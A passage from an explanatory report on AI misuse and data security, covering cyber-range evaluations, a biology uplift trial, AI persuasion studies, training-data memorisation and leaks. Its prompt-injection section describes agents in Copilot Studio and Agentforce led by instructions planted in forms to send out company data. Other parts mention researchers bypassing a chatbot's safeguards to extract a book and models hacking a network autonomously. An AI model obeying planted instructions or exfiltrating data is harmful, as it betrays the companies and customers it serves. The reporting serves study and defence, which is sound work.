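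Choosing the baseline is harder, because every developer may be able to say each year that its new model adds little risk beyond last year's. If ten successive models each raise some risk by 25% over the previous one, the risk ends up more than nine times as high as it started (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). Comparing each model only with its predecessor would never reveal a large increase.

### From a test score to an estimate of loss

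Many assessments of dangerous abilities begin with a test, such as a set of hacking puzzles. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that the score measures only part of the risk, and that an analyst also needs to know how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do with it.

Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, is one example. Language models can write such messages fluently and cheaply, but reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sharp fall after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that had given away web addresses. The difficulty of writing messages probably never limited phishing.

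The tests may even have scored models on the wrong quality. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes convincing emails wouldn't help those scammers. These figures describe the first year or so of ChatGPT and don't cover models that can run a scam from beginning to end, but the warning about test scores still applies.

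Threat modelling links a language model's test scores to the losses its misuse could cause. The analyst writes out an attack step by step, estimates the chance of success at each step without AI, and then estimates how a language model with a given test score would change each chance. Murray and colleagues built nine threat models of cyberattacks, taking the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They tied the estimates to scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Their experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of yearly losses.

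The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. They also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. Language models simulating the experts usually predicted less uplift in the quantities than the humans did.

When an analyst multiplies several uncertain factors, the product is more uncertain than any one of them. Suppose that the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage per success are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. In the worst case, the product is wrong by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√3, or 6.7. An estimate of $100 million would then have a range of about $15 million to $670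 million. That range is far too wide for setting an insurance premium but may be narrow enough to decide which of two dangers to address first.

Murray and colleagues also estimated the losses if AI could reliably do every task in both sets, and these were significantly higher again than their estimate for the best AI of the time. Once models can solve every task in a test, evaluators can't use it to measure further increases in risk, so they have to keep building harder tests.

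### Breaking into a simulated company

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described how two OpenAI models had broken into the government body's most difficult practice network, which lasted only one round of testing. The network, Zero Energy, imitates an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had deliberately left a weak route into an earlier network but left none into Zero Energy, so the models had to find a way in that the builders did not know about.

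*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network that the security company SpecterOps helped build and whose design Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. The goal was to gain administrative control over the research department's Windows systems, and AISI gave the models no other guidance.

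| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five-hour figure in many headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

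Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate against this network. If the true rate were below 78%, twelve straight successes would occur less than 5% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them. One Windows protection against password theft was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services and was smaller than most companies' networks. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start, a position the institute compares to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

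Other conditions probably made the task harder. The models had no internet access and no employees to trick. Real companies also accumulate old and forgotten machines, which are often the easiest way in, and Zorz notes that Zero Energy had none. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human partner could improve on it.

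The test measured only one factor in expected harm, the chance that the middle part of an attack succeeds. It did not measure whether the models could avoid detection on a live network, how much damage they would do there, how many people would attempt such attacks, or how much the models would help a human attacker. Criminals and states do use language models in real intrusions, but a test on a simulated network with no defenders cannot show how often those intrusions would succeed.

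The speed of change is more striking than the score. As recently as April, it was news that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute had expected it to remain difficult for some time. According to Thesis9, the institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026.

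Some tasks are still too hard for GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety policy. One criterion for this level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target. The institute believes its results support the rating. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on help with riskier security tasks and gives a more permissive version only to approved users. If the safeguards hold, the public can use the model but not all the capabilities the institute observed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’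 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A hacking agent can do the whole job on a computer, whereas making a biological weapon requires somebody to work with living material. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help with that work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, used a harmless virus to try to learn the general skills needed to produce one.

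The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Nobody taught either group any technique. Participants received a goal and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

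Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. In the easiest of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks. It suggested that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

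Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with language models considered them less useful at the end than in the second week. Some manual skills are probably easier to learn from a video than from a written explanation. The models were also often wrong about which materials a task needed, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise such mistakes.

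The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out that the models helped somewhat. In the opening example, even a modest effect would be expensive. If a model multiplied the 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss by 1.4, the expected cost would rise by $40 million a year. At the top of the trial's range it would rise by $162 million, and at the bottom it would fall by $26 million. These figures don't estimate the real risk of an attack, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. But they show why readers can disagree about whether the trial is reassuring.

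Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial's result, since the developers were testing whether significant help was possible, while the trial tested whether it was large enough to detect among 153 people. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so its estimate is better evidence about the obstacles novices face than about how much current models can help them.

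### A quarter of an hour of argument

A language model can persuade someone entirely through conversation, without having to break into a network or grow a virus. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 15 minutes with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

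| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose or prepared them | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Representative sample of 132 online workers | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Top tenth or so of 1,154 people in a persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
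| The same debaters after coaching | 43 of them, after about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

The human debaters had strong incentives to persuade. They received pay for their research and could win up to £1,000 in prizes, on top of a bonus for each conversation. They also picked the policies they expected to argue best. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

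The AI's main advantage was its speed. It replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. A propagandist would therefore lose little persuasive power by letting the model make up facts.

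In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This result is the most relevant to fraud, since scammers also need to get money from strangers. But giving part of an unexpected pound to a legitimate charity is much easier than sending one's savings to a stranger.

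When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, most of the effect had faded. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The effect doesn't need to last if a model persuades people shortly before an election or a bank transfer, but somebody trying to change a society's opinions would have to keep talking to people.

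The other difficulty is getting people to talk. A million fourteen-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours. Human persuaders would cost £2.8 million at £12 an hour, the basic rate in the first experiment, while a model could hold many of the conversations at once. But the model would still need a million people willing to chat about policy, and the participants in the experiments had chosen to take part in paid research. A recommender system reaches people who are already scrolling but has a much smaller effect on each, so a campaign might use a recommender system to find an audience and a language model to persuade them.

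### What 272 experts expect

Experiments like these measure parts of the problem, but none gives the probability of a catastrophe, so the remaining option is to ask people who have studied it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds so that the organisers can see where they agree.

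Experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, lists the five risks that still had a chance of 10% or more if everyone took practical, cost-effective precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and inequality and the concentration of power at 11% each.

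A 12% chance over five years is about 2.5% a year. With a loss of $100 billion, the expected cost would be about $2.5 billion a year, 25 times the figure in the opening example.

Putting these numbers straight into the formula could mislead, for two reasons. First, the survey reports averages, which a few high answers can raise a lot. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%, although nobody believes 10%. Second, the categories overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were largely different names for the same few events, it could be closer to 10%.

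The threshold for a catastrophe also matters. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $100 billion increase spread over many ordinary crimes might count as a catastrophe. An expert who gives a high number may have had in mind either this kind of increase or a single great disaster.

Experts' forecasts about AI have been both too high and too low. Before the biology trial, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the central tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the large benefit they expected did not appear. The UK institute's forecasts about hacking, however, were repeatedly too low. Perhaps people who know how well a model does on written tests overestimate how much it can help a beginner in a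 laboratory and underestimate how quickly it will improve at work it can do alone on a computer.

A survey of this kind is best at showing priorities. A government can learn from it that informed people worry more about weapons and cyberattacks than about most other risks on the list, and that few of them think ordinary precautions would be enough. It can't show that 12% is more accurate than 2%. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that the team was not saying these things would definitely happen, only that experts thought them worth attention. The survey also groups risks by type of harm, not type of system, so it can't show how much of the danger comes from general-purpose models.

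### Whether generality makes misuse severe

A general-purpose model may not be good enough at any dangerous task to do severe harm. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are equally general-purpose, and both can write a poem, translate a contract or try to break into a network. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. The general-purpose models in the biology trial helped novices only a little.

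A narrow system can also be dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described a model that proposes new molecules for medicines but cannot write text. It normally avoids toxic molecules. When they had it look for toxicity instead, within hours it proposed some 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic.

Biological design tools, which learn from data on proteins or genes and propose new ones, raise a similar concern. They are valuable for developing vaccines and medicines. Each produces only one kind of output, so they are as narrow as a voice cloner, but their misuse could at worst do far more harm. Some narrow scientific models would rank among the most dangerous AI systems if judged only by the damage that one successful misuse could cause.

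Causing harm with a tool that proposes molecules takes expertise. Somebody has to judge which proposals are realistic, make one and test it, and the few people who can do this are mostly busy with legitimate research. The damage per successful attack may be huge, but the expected harm is limited because there are few potential attackers and most would fail. A general-purpose language model could partly replace the missing expert by explaining the tool, interpreting its output and planning the next step, in the same way that ChatGPT guided a self-described novice through installing a face-swapping program. More people would then be able to use the narrow tool's dangerous ability.

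This reply is convincing about work done on a computer but weaker about the rest. The novices in the trial could ask a language model anything they liked for eight weeks, and nearly all of them still failed. A written explanation does not provide manual skill, materials or the experience to notice when something has gone wrong. Trained scientists already have these, but they also need a language model's explanations less. The people who would gain most are probably those with laboratory training in one field who want to work in another, and the trial included nobody like that.

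The models' breadth seems to have mattered directly in the attack on Zero Energy. According to the institute's technical report, they drew on knowledge of cryptography, operating systems and network traffic analysis, and built or repaired their own tools. A narrow program that searches for one type of flaw could not have combined these skills. In the persuasion experiments, too, the AI had plenty of facts on all ten policies, whereas the debaters had to spend hours reading about them.

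The severity of misuse may depend more on how far the harm spreads after the first success than on either breadth or skill. A scammer has to persuade each victim separately, even with a language model's help, so a thousand scams do roughly a thousand times the damage of one. A contagious disease or self-copying malware reaches new victims without any further work by the attacker, so a model that helps with one even once may contribute to disproportionate damage.

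## Data security problems found in all four kinds of system

All four kinds of system store personal data or can access it, so a thief can profit from one without using any of its abilities. Most of the ways this data leaks also occur in other software. The exception is prompt injection, which works only on a model that follows written instructions.

### Stored records

Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair company, uses an AI assistant called Samantha to chat with customers, answer calls and book appointments. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) reports finding about 3.7 million of the company's records in three databases that had no password or encryption. About 2.1 million were transcripts of typed chats, and 1.4 million were recordings of phone calls with their transcripts. The records contained names, home addresses, email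 addresses and details of appliances and repair visits.

The parent company, Transformco, closed the databases the day after Fowler reported them. Fowler could not tell how long they had been open, whether Sears or a contractor ran them, or whether anyone else had found them. The data was exposed, but nobody has shown that it was stolen.

Even ordinary details, such as a customer's address, the model of their dishwasher and the date of its repair, can help a fraudster pose convincingly as the repair company over the phone. The recordings are a more serious problem. When some customers failed to hang up, the system went on recording for up to four hours, including conversations unrelated to the repair. Criminals could also use the recordings to clone customers' voices, which, unlike passwords, cannot be changed.

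The logs could also help people trick the chatbot. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler points out that such records can reveal a chatbot's instructions and internal logic. Someone who wants an undeserved refund could study which stories have worked before.

The other systems store different data. A recommender's log of what a user watched may suggest an illness or a sexual orientation that the user has never mentioned. A voice or image generator may keep the recordings and photographs that users upload, often of people who have never used the service. If a nudification site left its files unsecured, the leak would expose its victims a second time.

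Sensitive details are hardest to remove from language-model conversations. Sears could predict that its logs would contain addresses and could have removed them after each visit. Language-model users, however, put medical results, contracts and program code into the same chat window, so a developer cannot know in advance which parts to remove.

Deleting records sooner means a leak exposes fewer of them, whatever they contain. If a company's traffic is steady and it keeps conversations for 30 days instead of two years, a leak exposes about a twenty-fourth as many. But deletion also makes misuse harder to detect, because developers use stored conversations to find it. Anthropic found that the platform giving virologists covert access to Claude had used a service with no data retention to hide the virologists' questions.

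### Stolen access keys

Salesloft's chatbot Drift sends information it collects from website visitors to other software used by the companies that run it. For many companies, that software is Salesforce, a widely used database of customers and sales. Drift connects with an access token, a long string of characters that works like a key, instead of a password. Anyone who copies the token can usually open the same records.

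*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group that Google could not identify used stolen Drift tokens from about 8 August 2025. The group counted the records in each company's Salesforce database, including customer accounts, possible sales and support cases. It then exported them in bulk and searched the copies for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Support cases are presumably worth searching because people asking for help sometimes paste in their login details. The group deleted its export jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

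The thefts from Salesforce continued until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft told customers that day that it had "detected a security issue" and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google issued its warning on 26 August and broadened it on 28 August, after discovering that the group had also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

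By then the danger extended well beyond Salesforce, because the group had taken valid tokens for hundreds of online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security. Salesloft had more than 5,000 customers, and Google advised every company using Drift to treat all tokens connected to it as potentially compromised. At the start of September it was still unclear how the group had obtained the tokens.

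The group could steal the data without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce or tricking the chatbot with a crafted message. Such thefts are hard to notice because the intruder does only what the token permits. Joshua Wright, a security specialist, calls the underlying problem "authorization sprawl". Companies can limit it by issuing tokens that expire quickly and allow only the necessary actions. For example, a chatbot that only adds new sales contacts does not need permission to export every support case.

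Any add-on with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thieves, so AI mattered here mainly as a reason for connecting the systems. How much a stolen key exposes depends on what the system is connected to. A key to a customer-service system may give access to one company's records on all its customers, while a key to a personal agent may give access to one person's email, files and calendar. A key to a recommender's data could expose the habits of everyone on the platform. Most voice and image generators connect to little else, so a thief with a key can mainly generate material at the owner's expense, and perhaps see saved files.

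### Identifying people from ratings and recommendations

Data can also reveal people's identities after a company has removed their names. In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendation system. It replaced names with numbers and assured subscribers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

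*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that people could be identified from the anonymized film ratings Netflix had published. Suppose somebody knows a few films a colleague has rated, and roughly when. A program compares these facts with every record and scores each one, giving more weight to matches on obscure films than on popular ones. It selects the top-scoring record only if its score is well above the second-best. This reduces false matches, which are a risk because Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the colleague's may not be among them.

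The program could pick out 99% of records from eight ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

So few facts are enough to identify someone because people's tastes vary so much. If one subscriber in 1,000 has rated an obscure film, about 480 people in the data have. If a second film is equally obscure and unrelated to the first, on average fewer than one subscriber would have rated both by chance, so somebody who has rated both is easy to find.

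Narayanan and Shmatikov also matched public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, a film website, to the records of known Netflix users, and uncovered apparent political preferences. They argued that the test is whether publication harms any subscribers, even if most people don't care who knows what films they watch, because someone whose viewing suggests a secret may care a great deal. The harm can also last, since anyone who links a viewing history to a name can use it to identify the same person under a new pseudonym.

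Sometimes an outsider can learn private information without any leaked data, because recommendations contain traces of other people's behaviour. Suppose an online shop shows, for each product, what its buyers also bought. An acquaintance knows that Ben has bought three unusual books, and checks the lists for those books every day. If the same book on divorce law appears on all three lists overnight, Ben has probably bought it. The method works poorly for bestsellers, where one purchase hardly affects the list. A shop can make the method harder to use by updating lists less often, or by showing an item only after many people have bought it.

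### What models remember from training

Language and image models can also reveal parts of their training data. Training normally spreads what a model learns from one document across millions of weights, but the model sometimes memorises a passage and can repeat it word for word. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduced personal contact details. Memorisation tends to increase with model size and with how often a passage appears in the data. Rare or unique strings are also at risk, and a longer prompt makes them easier to recover.

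It is hard to prove that a model has memorised something, because any good model can finish "the capital of France is", whether or not it has seen that exact sentence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 had seen in training with 5,000 similar passages from articles written later. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its continuation matched the original exactly.

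| Length of continuation | Exact matches for training text | Matches expected without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the short matches could therefore have been good guesses. The long matches are much better evidence. Even the 0.04% is probably too high, because it is based on a single match with text that turned out to have been in the training data.

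Memorised text may still be almost impossible to extract. If a model has probability *p* of producing a passage on each attempt, it takes about 3/*p* attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting some memorised passages would take longer than the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts a second.

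Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting their training data, but these have not always worked. In late summer 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four chatbots the opening words of a book and asked them to continue (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to get around any refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, or 4%. Across eleven copyrighted books, most attempts recovered no more than 10%.

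How readily a model reproduces famous books is a poor guide to how readily it reveals personal data, because the internet contains many copies and quotations of those books, while a private person's phone number may appear only once. An attacker also needs to know how the text begins, as Ahmed and colleagues did, or to find it by chance.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models whose full training data is public and found that ordinary users are less likely to come across long passages of it. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were complete copies of training text of 50 tokens or more. When the prompt was the beginning of a training document, the figure was between 14 and 52 in 10,000. With no prompt at all, the models often copied about as much as they did when prompted with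 training text, but most of it was software licences, code and templates. The risk to any one person is thus probably small, but a leak is hard to repair because a developer cannot simply find and delete one phone number among billions of weights, the way a company can delete a row from a database.

Image generators can also memorise their training data. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites early studies in which Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, reproduced a non-trivial portion of its training images. An attacker can recover such images by generating many pictures and looking for near-copies. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack that recovered 1,280 training pictures from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection. But that attack relied on searching the collection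 and on training several models on different parts of it, and an outsider can rarely do either.

The small add-on files that adapt a generator to one subject deserve more concern. These files memorise more of their training data as developers give them more capacity. If someone trains one on a few dozen private photographs and shares it, other users might recover pictures close to the originals.

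Customer-service systems inherit whatever their underlying model has memorised. Training the model further on the company's own customer chats adds a new risk. A system that only looks up documents when it needs them avoids that added risk, but someone may manipulate it into looking up the wrong ones.

### Prompt injection

Programmers mostly know how to stop a database from running data as commands. A program sends the command with a blank in it, then separately sends a customer's surname to fill the blank. Even if the customer types "delete all records" as a surname, the database treats it as a surname.

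Language models have no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model reads all become tokens in one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict what comes next. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give their own instructions priority. But the model learns this priority as a tendency, the way it learns grammar, and unusual text can override it.

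A rule that an agent must ignore every instruction in a document would not work, because an employee may reasonably ask it to read an email and do what the sender asks. Whether the agent should obey a sentence in that email depends on who wrote it, what it means and what the employee wanted. The model has to judge all this from text that an attacker may have written to mislead it. Filters help, but an attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through, as a customer might by repeating a false refund claim.

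Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which lets companies build agents that handle their documents and enquiries, had this weakness in 2026. The security firm Capsule Security found that an outsider could make such an agent send out company data by putting instructions into a form the agent would later read. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10 and shows that an attacker needed no account and no action by an employee.

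Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on 15 January 2026. Capsule later said the fix did not fully prevent the leak, according to the news site Claw Times. An AI-written assessment in the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* describes the flaw as "exploited in practice", but STAR Labs lists it as not exploited. That description may refer to Capsule's own demonstration.

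Capsule found a similar weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce fixed the specific case and also changed the default so that a person has to confirm actions an agent takes by email. This gives an employee a chance to stop the data from leaving, but it does not make the model any better at recognising hidden instructions. Confirmation also takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and employees who approve hundreds of harmless emails may stop reading them.

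Microsoft has repeatedly had to fix this kind of problem. TechRadar describes "SearchLeak", fixed in June 2026, which combined prompt injection with two ordinary software flaws. Clicking one link could expose data from a victim's inbox and stored files. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* describes another flaw, fixed in August, in which a specially written web address could make Copilot reveal sensitive data.

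These repairs are worth making even though the underlying weakness remains. To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read outsiders' text, access private data and send that data out. A company can often remove one of these abilities more reliably than it can teach the model to ignore every trick. For example, an agent that reads public forms may not need access to the whole customer database.

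Prompt injection can't affect an old scripted chatbot, which only displays stored answers. A language model that replaces the chatbot is vulnerable, even though it does the same job. Most recommenders and image generators are safe from data theft through prompt injection because they cannot look up private files or send messages. They lose that protection if a language model that can do those things controls them.

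### Shared suppliers

Few companies build an entire AI system themselves. A shop's chatbot may use one company's platform, another's language model and a third's computers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer's message passes through five companies, each with an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10%, even if the shop's own security is excellent.

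Companies use one such platform, Google's Dialogflow CX, to build chatbots for customer support, banking and health care, and can add their own short programs to a conversation. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the security company Varonis, reports that all the chatbots in a project that used such programs ran them in the same place, on computers managed by Google. Anyone allowed to edit one chatbot could replace a shared file there and take control of the others. An attacker could then read conversations as they happened, or make a chatbot ask customers for their passwords. The chatbot's settings would look normal afterwards, and the company's logs would not show the change.

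Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and Varonis published its findings in July. Google told Axios that it had "no known indication of customer compromise", and Varonis knew of no attacks either. This is only moderately reassuring because Varonis also considered an attack nearly impossible to detect.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker already needed permission to edit one of the company's chatbots, so the most likely attackers were a dishonest employee or someone who had taken over an employee's account. The attacker could also control only chatbots in the same project, not those of every company using Dialogflow. But a bank might let a contractor edit its branch-hours chatbot without realising that this gave the contractor access to conversations about loans.

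A supplier can also pass data on deliberately. Anthropic says that two of the companies it accused of distillation, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and saved answers for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Its customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but received Claude's answers. DeepSeek relayed requests from selected people who were using its models through other companies' coding tools.

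A third company, Xiaomi, answered its users with its own models but later replayed their saved conversations through Claude. The conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. Many of the conversations had come through routing services, which let a customer reach several companies' models through one connection and are popular in the United States and Europe.

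The relayed requests show how much people entrust to a general-purpose model. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to check whether one person was behaving abnormally. A DeepSeek user's requests contained working login details for a Russian government database. Both users had chosen a Chinese supplier, but their confidential data ended up with an American company.

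Most of this account comes from a competitor, but China's internet regulator has taken it seriously enough to investigate DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. If Anthropic is right, a business that built its customer-service chatbot on one of these models could have unknowingly sent its customers' messages to Anthropic, and checking the product's name would not have prevented this.

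| Route | General-purpose language model | Recommender system | Synthesis system | Customer-service system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Conversations and files on any subject | Histories of viewing, rating and buying | Voice samples, photographs and generated files | Chats, calls, addresses and orders |
| Stolen access keys | Email, files and other services connected to an agent | The platform's data on behaviour | Usually little beyond the user's account | The company's customer database |
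| Inference and memorisation | Passages of training text | Identities and purchases, deduced from ratings or suggestions | Near-copies of training images | Whatever its model has memorised, including customers' chats if the company trained it on them |
| Prompt injection | Yes, and serious if the model can reach private data | Rarely, because most take no written instructions | Rarely, unless a language model controls the generator | Only if it runs on a language model |
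| Shared suppliers | Resellers, routing services and cloud companies | Cloud and data companies | Cloud companies and the generator's developer | Chatbot platforms and model developers |

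## Cybercrime that uses or targets all four kinds of system

An AI system can have three roles in a crime. It is a tool if it does part of the criminal's work, such as writing a message or faking a voice. It is the target if the criminal wants something it holds or controls, such as the Drift chatbot's access tokens, which thieves stole. It is the channel if criminals reach their victims through it.

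A single crime can involve AI systems as tool, channel and target. A fraudster might use a video generator (the tool) to fake a clip of a film star recommending an investment, then pay a social network to have its recommender (the channel) show the clip to people likely to click on it. The fraudster might run the advert from a business account they hijacked by tricking the network's support chatbot (the target).

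| System | As the tool | As the target | As the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language model | Writes messages and code, holds conversations, and as an agent carries out attacks | Accounts and access keys, which thieves sell or use themselves | Talks to victims directly, behind an invented person |
| Recommender system | Rarely, since outsiders cannot instruct it | Its records of what users do | Shows scam adverts to the people most likely to respond |
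| Synthesis system | Fakes a voice, a face or a document | Saved recordings and photographs | Usually none, because the file travels by phone, video call or feed |
| Customer-service system | Pays a refund or resets a password for a fraudster | Customer records, and the accounts it can change | A hijacked chatbot could ask customers for their passwords |

The roles also show who could prevent a crime. A tool's developer can make it refuse, a channel's operator can screen what it shows, and a target's owner can limit what the system can do.

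### Scam adverts

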